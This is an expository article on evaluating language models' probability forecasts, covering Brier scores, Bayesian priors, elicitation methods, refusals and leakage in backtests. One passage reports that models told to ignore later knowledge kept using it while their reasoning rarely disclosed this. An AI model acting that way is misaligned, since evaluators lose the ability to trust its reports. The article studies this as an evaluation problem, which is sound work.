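# Scoring AI systems' probabilistic beliefs against later observed outcomes

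## Forecasts, priors and outcomes explained

A probabilistic forecast is a probability or probability distribution that a forecaster reports before learning the outcome. Meteorologists have long scored such forecasts against what happened. Glenn Brier published a score for them in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and AI researchers still use it. Language models can also estimate how likely something is, and researchers now score their estimates in much the same way.

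*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked language models without search tools how likely it was, as of 1 July 2026, that the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July. The models gave a hold probabilities between 0.60 and 0.83, but the bank raised its rate. This was a backtest, run after the meeting on models whose training data, as far as outsiders can tell, stopped before July. If one of the models had given a hold an 80% probability, how good would that forecast have been?

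Judged on this question alone, the 80% forecast was bad. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The hold didn't happen, so the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But an event with an 80% probability still fails to happen one time in five, and 16 July may have been one of those times.

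A single miss is only weak evidence that a model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a critic suspects that the events to which this model gives 80% happen only 60% of the time. A miss is twice as probable if the critic is right (0.4 against 0.2). With ten questions, the model gets six or fewer hits about 12% of the time if its 80% is accurate, and eight or more about 17% of the time if the true rate is 60%. With a hundred questions, the expected counts are 80 and 60, and chance typically moves each by only four or five, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. These figures assume that the questions are independent, whereas ten questions about the same rate decision provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten.

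Detecting smaller differences takes far more questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude, since replaced by newer ones, on up to about 1,500 recent questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The models saw only the question. Their average Brier scores were 0.183 to 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 for a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes. But the 95% interval around each average was still about 0.02 wide, not much narrower than the models' advantage.

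Counting right and wrong predictions would be simpler than scoring probabilities, but it discards most of the information in a forecast. Li and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence.

### Events and parameters

The Bank of Korea question is about an event, so it resolves once everyone can see whether the event happened. Scientists often want a probability for the value of a parameter instead, such as the share of patients who would recover under some treatment. As data accumulate, the plausible range narrows, but no one ever observes the true value directly, so a question about a parameter doesn't resolve.

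It is easy to confuse the probability that a forecasting model will perform well with the probability that the pattern it uses is real. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, with tools) looked for patterns in simulated financial returns, submitted a forecasting model, and gave a probability that it would beat the historical average over a later period. The researchers could check this forecast against what happened. Across the four language models they tested, the average probability behind a positive conclusion ranged from 54% to 69%, but the submitted forecasting models beat the historical average only 8% to 48% of the time. Neither set of figures gives the probability that the underlying coefficient (the number that says how strongly a predictor moves returns) differs from zero, because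 a real pattern can be too weak to beat the historical average and a useless model can beat it by luck.

### A recovery-rate example

Let θ be the long-run share of patients who recover. A doctor thinks θ is either 0.8 or 0.5, and puts probability 0.7 on the higher value and 0.3 on the lower. These two probabilities are the doctor's *prior*, a distribution over the parameter θ that the doctor fixes before seeing the data. This example is simplified. A realistic doctor would spread belief over every value between 0 and 1, and integrals would replace the sums below.

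The prior implies a forecast for the next patient. Averaging over the two possible rates gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, so the doctor's *predictive distribution* is 71% for recovery and 29% for no recovery. This forecast can resolve because it is about an observation.

Now three patients arrive, and only the first recovers. The *likelihood* of a value of θ is the probability of exactly these data if θ had that value.

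| Recovery rate θ | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.0224 | 0.374 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.0375 | 0.626 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0599 | 1.000 |

The total of the fourth column, 0.0599, is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. Dividing each entry in that column by the total gives the *posterior*, the doctor's distribution over θ after seeing the data. The doctor now leans towards 0.5, and the forecast for a fourth patient falls from 0.71 to about 0.61.

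The marginal likelihood also gives a way to compare experts. A more sceptical colleague, who had put only 0.3 on the higher rate, would have a marginal likelihood of 0.3 × 0.032 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.0971. The colleague's prior made the data about 1.6 times as probable, and statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor. *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts’ Beliefs* describes exactly this use: with the same model and the same data for everyone, the expert whose prior gave the data most probability ranks highest. (With three patients, nobody should take the ranking very seriously.)

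Many of the measures that compare a prior with data rely on one more quantity, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. It measures the information lost when a distribution Q stands in for a reference distribution P:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose patients recover 60% of the time and a forecaster keeps reporting 80%. Then the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), which is −0.173 + 0.277, or about 0.105. If the forecaster had reported 60%, both logarithms would be zero and so would the divergence. If patients recovered 80% of the time and the forecaster reported 60%, the divergence would be about 0.092. Because swapping the two probabilities changes the result, the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

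For a continuous parameter, the sum becomes an integral over θ. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means half a unit apart have a divergence of 0.125. Statisticians who test an expert's prior this way usually take the distribution that represents the data as P and the expert's prior as Q, because there may be many experts but only one set of data.

### Next-token probabilities

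A language model computes probabilities for what text comes next, which is different from forecasting an event. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, often at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a phrase gives the probability that the model will produce that phrase.

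The probabilities a language model assigns to text represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, not over the claim itself. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) made this point early, about OpenAI's GPT-3.

A model's probability for a phrase can depend on wording as well as meaning. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. Under one prompt the phrases get probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and under an equivalent prompt 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes while the total for the shared meaning stays at 0.60. Adding the probabilities of synonyms helps here, but 0.60 is still the probability of urgent-sounding language, which can be quite different from the probability that the patient is in an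 urgent state.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that synonyms are only part of the problem. A model trained to continue text reproduces what people write, and people don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. They cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Further training to answer questions well then changes the probabilities in a different way. Suppose a model has to predict the next toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time, whereas answering "heads" at random on 60% of occasions is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model with accuracy as its goal should therefore give the word "heads" a probability close to 1, even if it correctly puts the chance of heads at 60%.

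Wagner and Abend's remedy is to ask for the probability outright, so that it becomes part of the text and "60%" is itself the correct answer. This seems right about what the numbers mean, but it doesn't guarantee good numbers, and they concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated (events given 70% don't happen 70% of the time). Token probabilities can still be useful. In Dixon's experiments with two models, probabilities that he derived from the models' language did better than the confidence the same models stated. But he had fixed in advance which phrases stood for which state, and fitted a correction that he then tested on fresh cases. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree about which signal is better calibrated, and finds that the result can depend on how one measures, even for the same answers.

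### What the model holds, what it reports, and what it could have known

Whether an AI system's stated probability reflects a stable internal state is contested. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, acknowledges that researchers still debate whether language models have beliefs at all. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that a belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform and actually used, so a single verbal report can't establish one. It also cites work in which models' reported credences broke basic axioms of probability.

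In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at given odds. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

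For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Stated probabilities also measured the inferred number fairly well, especially in the strongest models. So for those models, on tasks like these, the stated probability is a reasonable proxy for whatever drives the model's choices. The experiment can't show what that is inside the network, and it doesn't establish whether the inferred number is a good forecast.

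To judge whether a reported probability was reasonable, one has to compare it with the best forecast that the available information allowed. The models forecasting the Bank of Korea's rate decision had extrapolated from a long run of holds. When Wang and colleagues let the models search material from before 1 July, they found a split vote on the rate committee, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, and no model then gave a hold more than a 30% chance. The earlier 80% forecast was perhaps reasonable given the model's training data but poor given the information that was public.

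A model can also read the decisive fact and fail to account for it in its forecast. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, includes a question on whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week. Every model read that the canal's caps allowed at most 226, so the answer would be yes only if transits reached that maximum. Three of the models still gave this a probability between 0.43 and 0.60, while the market price implied 0.06.

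A reasonable forecast can also score badly. Wang and colleagues asked models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, and they gave probabilities of 0.72 to 0.99. The film took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. The models scored very badly, but it is hard to say how much better anyone could have done with the information public at the time, though 0.99 looks reckless.

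### The order of the work

The evaluator first elicits a definite probability from the system. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses a standard form of question, "Will event E occur by time s?" One of its examples asks whether US consumer prices would show a rise of at least 4.0% over the year in the March 2026 report. The model gives its probability p at some earlier time t, using only what was available then. The evaluator then waits for the outcome or, in a backtest, simulates the wait. A backtest risks leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data, its search results or the wording of the question. Once the question resolves, the outcome y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and a scoring rule turns p and y into a number. The rule should be proper, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score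 by reporting its actual probability. Finally, the evaluator interprets the average score over many questions and compares it with the score of a market, a human forecaster, another model or a constant guess.

Computing a score requires only p and y, not access to the system's internals, so it works the same way for a language model, a doctor or a weather bureau. The measures that statisticians built for testing an expert's prior need more. The Data Agreement Criterion, for instance, compares how far an expert's prior and a deliberately vague prior each lie from the data, and computing it requires the expert's full distribution over θ. A language model doesn't come with such a distribution written down, and researchers disagree about whether it has anything that should be called a prior.

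Its forecasts don't easily reveal the missing distribution either. The doctor in the recovery example gave the first patient a 71% chance of recovery. Another doctor, completely certain that θ is 0.71, would have given the same forecast and received the same score, even though their priors have almost nothing in common. The difference shows only if someone keeps asking for forecasts as outcomes come in. After one recovery and two failures, the doctor with two candidate rates forecasts 61%, while the certain doctor still forecasts 71%.

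## Getting a probability out of the system

A language model can give quite different probabilities for the same event depending on how an evaluator asks. The two oldest methods are to read the probabilities that the model computes for its next token and to ask it to write down a number. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark for numerical forecasts, credits the first to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and the second to several papers, among them one by Tian and colleagues (2023). The models tested in the 2022 and 2023 papers are now several generations old. Evaluators can also sample many answers and count how often each one appears, or infer a probability from the bets a model accepts. For a quantity such as an inflation rate, they need a range or a whole distribution instead of a single probability.

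### Asking for a number

Smolin and Wilder's prompt for kidney disease is typical. It asks the model to estimate the probability that a patient has the disease, giving its reasoning first and then a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format that software can read. The reasoning must come before the number to affect it. A profile of the patient follows these instructions. The method needs one call to the model and no special access.

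Strictly, asking a model for a probability measures only what it writes in response. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, though, this single answer predicted the model's other answers with over 90% of the accuracy achieved by predicting each one from all the rest.

Models also favour round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the five most probable tokens at the point where two models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. More than 92% of those tokens' combined probability fell on multiples of five, which make up about a fifth of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 20, the share fell below 70%. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected 960 stated probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B and found just eight distinct values. Of the 960 answers, 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95. Rounding 0.52 to 0.5 hardly matters, but if a model never states a probability below 0.05,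 its answers can't distinguish a one-in-twenty event from a one-in-a-thousand event.

The effect of wording seems to be small on average. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduced the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, tested five models with a default prompt, a shorter one, a longer one and a rewritten one, and no model's Brier score moved by more than 0.01. Answers to individual questions could still have changed more, and reversing the question is a tougher test. A model might give 0.7 to "yes" and, when asked separately, 0.4 to "no", which implies 0.6 for "yes". Averaging the two probabilities for "yes", which gives 0.65 in this example, improved calibration for four of the five models.

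### Reading the token probabilities

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a central bank will hold its rate, and the model's next-token probabilities are 0.48 for "Yes", 0.06 for "yes", 0.33 for "No" and 0.03 for "no", with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. The evaluator adds the probabilities of each answer's spellings, which gives 0.54 for yes and 0.36 for no, and divides each by their total of 0.90. The renormalised probability of yes is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60.

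Li and colleagues followed these steps with the 100 most probable tokens. They also recorded the total before renormalising, and its median was 0.968. A low total suggests that the model was about to write something else.

Using token probabilities takes only one call to the model, but a developer may not offer access to them. The method suits models that answer immediately. A reasoning model may write pages before its "yes", and by then the text has largely determined the answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses token probabilities for models that don't reason first and asks reasoning models to state a number.

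The first token can also point to a different answer from the one the model writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented what chat-trained models went on to write in multiple-choice tests, especially where the models were likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust than first-token answers to small changes in the question. Both papers tested models that are now old, but chat training still strongly affects first tokens. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Google's Gemma4-31B gave its most probable opening token a probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, while the version without chat training spread its probability much more widely. Yet forcing the chat version to open with a less probable token barely changed how often it got the answer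 right. This shows that a first-token probability near 1 can reflect a habit of phrasing, though it is only suggestive for forecasting, because the opening word of a maths solution isn't a forecast.

Li and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated ones from the same model. They used 160 items with three possible labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 for token probabilities and 0.122 for stated ones. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token method gave "no" to both the statement and its negation, whereas the stated probabilities erred more often towards "yes" to both. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the method and not from the model's judgement of the case. The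 test had reasoning switched off and measured only consistency, so it doesn't establish which probabilities would forecast better.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar trends with both methods on 191 graduate-level science questions, but more variance in the token-based numbers. Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, not forecasts. An evaluator with access to both numbers should probably try both on questions that have already resolved, then commit to one before the real test.

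*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses the mean probability of all the tokens in an answer, alongside a stated score. The mean is best avoided for forecasting. Most tokens in a long answer are predictable from grammar alone, so the mean can be high whatever probability the model assigns to the event.

### Sampling many answers and counting

An evaluator can get a probability by asking the system for a plain "yes" or "no" several times in separate calls, at a temperature above zero (temperature sets how much randomness goes into picking tokens). Seven "yes" answers out of ten give a probability of 0.7. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but ten calls cost ten times as much as one and can only give probabilities in multiples of 0.1.

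*LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared this with stated probabilities on real forecasting questions. It also tried a version that weights each "yes" or "no" by the model's confidence in it. The Brier scores were:

| Model | Stated probability | Stated, both directions averaged | Share of "yes" in ten answers | Share weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.165 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.231 | 0.201 |
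| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.173 | 0.165 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.180 | 0.238 | 0.205 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.196 | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.214 |

Plain counting was barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, and for Llama 4 Scout it was worse. Calibration results were mixed, with counting slightly better for two models.

Having only ten answers can't explain most of the loss. If a model answers "yes" with probability p each time, counting ten answers adds p(1 − p)/10 to the expected Brier score, which is never more than 0.025. Counting raised these models' scores by between 0.052 and 0.074. The rest probably arises because the count measures how often the model picks an answer. As with Wagner and Abend's coin, a model optimized for accuracy should pick the likelier answer every time, so the count comes out at 0 or 1.

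Prophet Arena's prompts normally include market prices. A model can restate a price as a probability but can't express it in a single "yes", so the gap may be smaller on questions without a market.

The same thing happens with more than two options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to name one flight destination, repeated the request 300 times, and got two different airports. A single request for a distribution produced 35 airports. For survey opinions, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) cites work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which stated distributions also did better than token probabilities and sampled answers.

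*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that chat-trained models avoided round numbers when asked to choose a number, while versions without that training did not. Models favor round numbers when they state their confidence, so a habit seen under one method may not carry over to another.

### Inferring a probability from bets

One way to get a probability is to offer the model a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. At probability p the expected gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder offered gains of 19, 9, 4 and 2 points, which correspond to thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A model that accepts the first three bets and declines the last behaves as if the probability were between 20% and 33.3%.

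Offering bets doesn't require access to token probabilities, but each bet takes a separate call to the model, and four bets only narrow the probability to a range. These four couldn't distinguish 40% from 90%. The model's answers may also be inconsistent, since it can accept a bet and then decline a more generous one. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted a curve to the model's choices across many cases and took the point where acceptance reached 50% as its threshold.

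Inferring a model's probability from the bets it accepts assumes that the model maximizes its expected points. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when the prompt stated the threshold directly. This could be risk aversion, in which case the inferred probability is too low. The strongest models mostly did not show this difference.

An evaluator can check whether the framing affects a system's answers by presenting the same problem as different stories. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) generates bets, insurance policies and contracts from one threshold, the probability at which accepting breaks even. At 25%, for instance, a policy costs 100 and pays out 400, while a bet risks 100 to win 300. Rounding the amounts moves the threshold slightly (a payout of 330 instead of 333 turns 30% into 30.3%), so the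 procedure recomputes it from the numbers in the finished prompt.

### Ranges and distributions

Token probabilities are awkward for quantities because a number such as 43.1 usually takes several tokens, so evaluators mostly ask the system to write out its estimate and uncertainty instead. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) requests a best estimate and a 95% interval, then checks whether about 95% of the intervals contain the true value. Very wide intervals would contain it too, so the paper also measures their width relative to the estimate.

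Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, drew on protocols that statisticians use with human experts. In the quartile method, the expert names the value that the quantity is equally likely to fall above or below, then splits each half in the same way. In the "roulette" method, the expert distributes chips over bins to form a histogram, so with 20 chips each is worth 5%. Selby and colleagues made the model follow a protocol and finish with a named distribution such as Beta(1, 1), which is flat between 0 and 1. (How well such priors agree with data is the subject of a later section.)

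The format can determine the probability, especially for extreme values. Suppose a model gives 2.6%, 2.9% and 3.2% as its quartiles for inflation, and the question is whether inflation will exceed 4.0%. A normal distribution with those quartiles gives about 0.7%, while a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, gives about 3.4%. If the model had filled in a histogram with 20 chips, each worth 5%, it would have had to choose between 0% and 5%. An evaluator who cares about rare outcomes should ask about them directly.

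### Several answers to one question

Ask a model for a probability three times and it may answer 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If the event happens, the separate Brier scores are 0.16, 0.04 and 0, which average 0.067. Averaging the forecasts first gives 0.8, and a score of 0.04. The difference isn't luck. For any set of forecasts p₁ to pₙ with mean p̄, and either outcome y,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

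The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.027 here. Averaging the forecasts before scoring removes it. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.667 and 0.640, which also differ by 0.027.

The median gives no such guarantee, though it does protect against a single extreme answer. If the forecasts are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 and the event doesn't happen, the median scores 0.81, the separate forecasts' scores average 0.54, and the mean scores 0.40.

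An evaluation can legitimately score each sample or the mean of several samples. Scoring each sample estimates how well a user does by asking once, while scoring the mean evaluates a system that makes several calls per question. The evaluation has to state which it uses, because otherwise one model can beat another simply through averaging. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* takes five samples for each of 965 questions and scores all 4,825 forecasts, with the median of five as a secondary check. Because five forecasts of the same event are not independent observations, it computes uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

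The samples should also come from separate runs because, as *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points out, five estimates in one reply depend on each other. Even separately drawn answers can be too alike if they follow from the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then drew several final answers from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning, so resampling only the final answer misses much of the spread in a model's answers.

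### Missing evidence and misjudged evidence

A better elicitation method won't help much when a system lacks the relevant facts, as was the case for the models that expected the Bank of Korea to hold its rate. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates missing information from poor reporting in agents that search for news before forecasting. It defines three probabilities: the best forecast from everything available on the date, the best forecast from what the agent retrieved, and the forecast the agent reported. The *information gap* lies between the first two, and the *reporting gap* lies between the last two. If the scoring rule is strictly proper and there is no leakage, the expected shortfall is the sum of the two gaps.

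Suppose an agent finds the same thin evidence in two equally common kinds of case. The full record supports 0.8 in one kind and 0.2 in the other, so the best forecast from the thin evidence is 0.5. The agent reports 0.7. Under the Brier score, its information gap is 0.3² = 0.09 and its reporting gap is 0.2² = 0.04. Its total shortfall is the average of (0.8 − 0.7)² and (0.2 − 0.7)², which is 0.13, the sum of the two gaps.

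For real events, nobody knows the two ideal forecasts, so Ye and colleagues swapped parts between systems. They trained GLM-4.5-Air to search and forecast, saved the articles that the trained and untrained versions found, and gave both sets to models without search tools. The Brier scores from this experiment add up the squared errors over all answer options, so they range from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with those above.

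| Model reading the articles | Articles found by untrained version | Articles found by trained version | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Better articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. With the articles held fixed, the trained version beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain from training came from better use of the evidence. The evidence itself still matters, since removing all the articles worsened every model's score by about 0.10 or more. The experiment measures how much each gap shrank but not how much of it remains. The reporting gap includes faulty reasoning as well as a poor choice of number, so changing the elicitation method can close only part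 of it.

### Refusals and records

Some answers contain no usable probability. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that most of its invalid responses were requests for clarification, which are reasonable but can't be scored. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tries to prevent unusable answers with a prompt in which the model is instructed to always give a number and to fall back on the base rate (how often such events usually happen). This produces a full set of forecasts, but some may reflect the instruction more than any view the model has of the event.

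The treatment of missing answers can change a result considerably. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions with an average Brier score of 0.15. Dropping the other ten leaves its score at 0.15, which rewards a model for refusing hard questions. Filling them in with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.16, and giving each the worst possible score of 1 gives 0.235. *From Prompts to Posteriors* fills in 0.5, which is harmless there because fewer than one answer in a thousand is missing. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 answers were readable. This kept nearly every case for most models but only 63% for Llama 3.1 70B on the game Werewolf, and the dropped cases may well differ from the rest.

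An evaluation should therefore record:

- the full prompt, including the system prompt, the answer scale and any instruction about base rates
- the exact model version, the dates of the calls, and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the temperature, and how much answers vary when the evaluator repeats a question (Li and colleagues read the same token probabilities twice on 20 items and got identical figures only 76% of the time)
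- the tools the model could use, and the latest date of anything it could retrieve
- the number of samples, whether each came from a separate run, and whether the evaluator scored each one or took the mean or median first
- the parsing rule, including any rounding or limits on extreme values, and for token probabilities the accepted spellings and the total before renormalising
- the number of refusals and unreadable answers for each model, and the score or probability that replaced them

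## Choosing questions whose answers come later

The alternative to a backtest is a *live test*, in which the system forecasts events that are still undecided and the evaluator waits for the outcomes. Live tests are slower than backtests, which give a score the same day, but leakage in a backtest can be hard to notice.

### Live tests and backtests

To run a live test, the evaluator writes questions with closing dates and rules for settling them, then collects time-stamped forecasts. After the closing dates, the evaluator records the outcomes and computes the scores. The outcomes cannot appear in training data or search results because they have not happened when the forecasts are made.

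The main cost is delay. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) tested six models on all 104 matches of a single tournament, which took 39 days, and that is quick. A question about the next US presidential election could take years. Each question also expires when it resolves, so a model that comes out a month later can't take the same live test. (*WorldCup Arena* also asked for a single choice in each betting market, so it doesn't provide probabilities to score.)

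In a backtest, the evaluator picks a past *forecast date* and a model whose training data end before that date. The questions must have made sense then and have resolved since. The evaluator gives the model only evidence from before the forecast date, asks for a probability, and scores it immediately.

Suitable questions are limited because they must have resolved between the end of the model's training data and today. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that this window was shrinking because developers were releasing models sooner after the training data ended and replacing them faster. A shorter window means fewer questions and shorter forecasting horizons.

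*ForecastGym* combines the two designs. Starting on 14 September 2026, its researchers ran searches on 150 open questions every two days through four commercial search services and saved the results. Once the questions had resolved, the researchers could give any model the saved results and ask for a forecast. Because the results were saved while the questions were open, they contain only information available at the time. But a model may still have learned the outcomes from its training data, so the researchers left GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had resolved, out of their ranking. Researchers also can't tell from the saved results what a different search query would have found. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that researchers still need to check whether scores from this kind of replay agree with live ones.

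### Outcomes in the training data

A developer's stated training cutoff is meant to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has no later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it could not identify a meeting. When the system prompt stated a cutoff of November 2023, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. System prompts can also reveal later events. One for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

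The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff, as long as the developer doesn't change the model or its system prompt afterwards. If using the release date leaves too few questions, Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions that had resolved before or after their training data ended, and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. Reading the models' reasoning didn't help much in detecting the use of later knowledge, because over 98% of the reasoning the researchers checked didn't explicitly mention later events.

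Some of the remaining advantage may have been legitimate. A model knows more about the months near the end of its training data, so it should forecast events close to that date better even if it has seen none of the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Relative to a human crowd, four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier scale. An auditor comparing older with newer questions would have wrongly suspected leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that an auditor can't distinguish leakage from recency using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions there are. Recency can't explain every case, though. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 that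 a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited ratifications it wasn't supposed to know about.

Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leakage by training two copies of an open Qwen model on the same text, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Questions without such documents showed no effect.

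Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leaked information and the event happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Evidence of leakage in current models is mixed. A jump in performance at a model's cutoff is stronger evidence of leakage than a gradual decline, since the effect of recency should fade smoothly. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with archived live forecasts from other OpenAI models and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 questions came before the cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but those tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

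### Search results from after the forecast date

Many backtests let the model search the web with a filter that should exclude pages from after the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions, with roughly 100 pages per question. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. They found four main causes:

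- Site owners update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 passed a filter set to November 2021 but listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question.
- Pages give wrong dates. One page that claimed a last update in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
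- Silence can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one by 2024.

On 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when shown clean pages and 0.108 when shown pages that leaked strongly. This gap overstates the effect of leaks in a typical backtest, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that gave the answer and showed the model the leaking pages without the clean ones.

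*ForecastGym* provides a more realistic comparison. For 60 of its questions, the researchers repeated the original searches after the outcomes were known, using each service's date filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from those search results.

| Search results | Questions where they all but state the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
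| Serper, searched later with filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched later with filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with filter | 92% | 0.080 |

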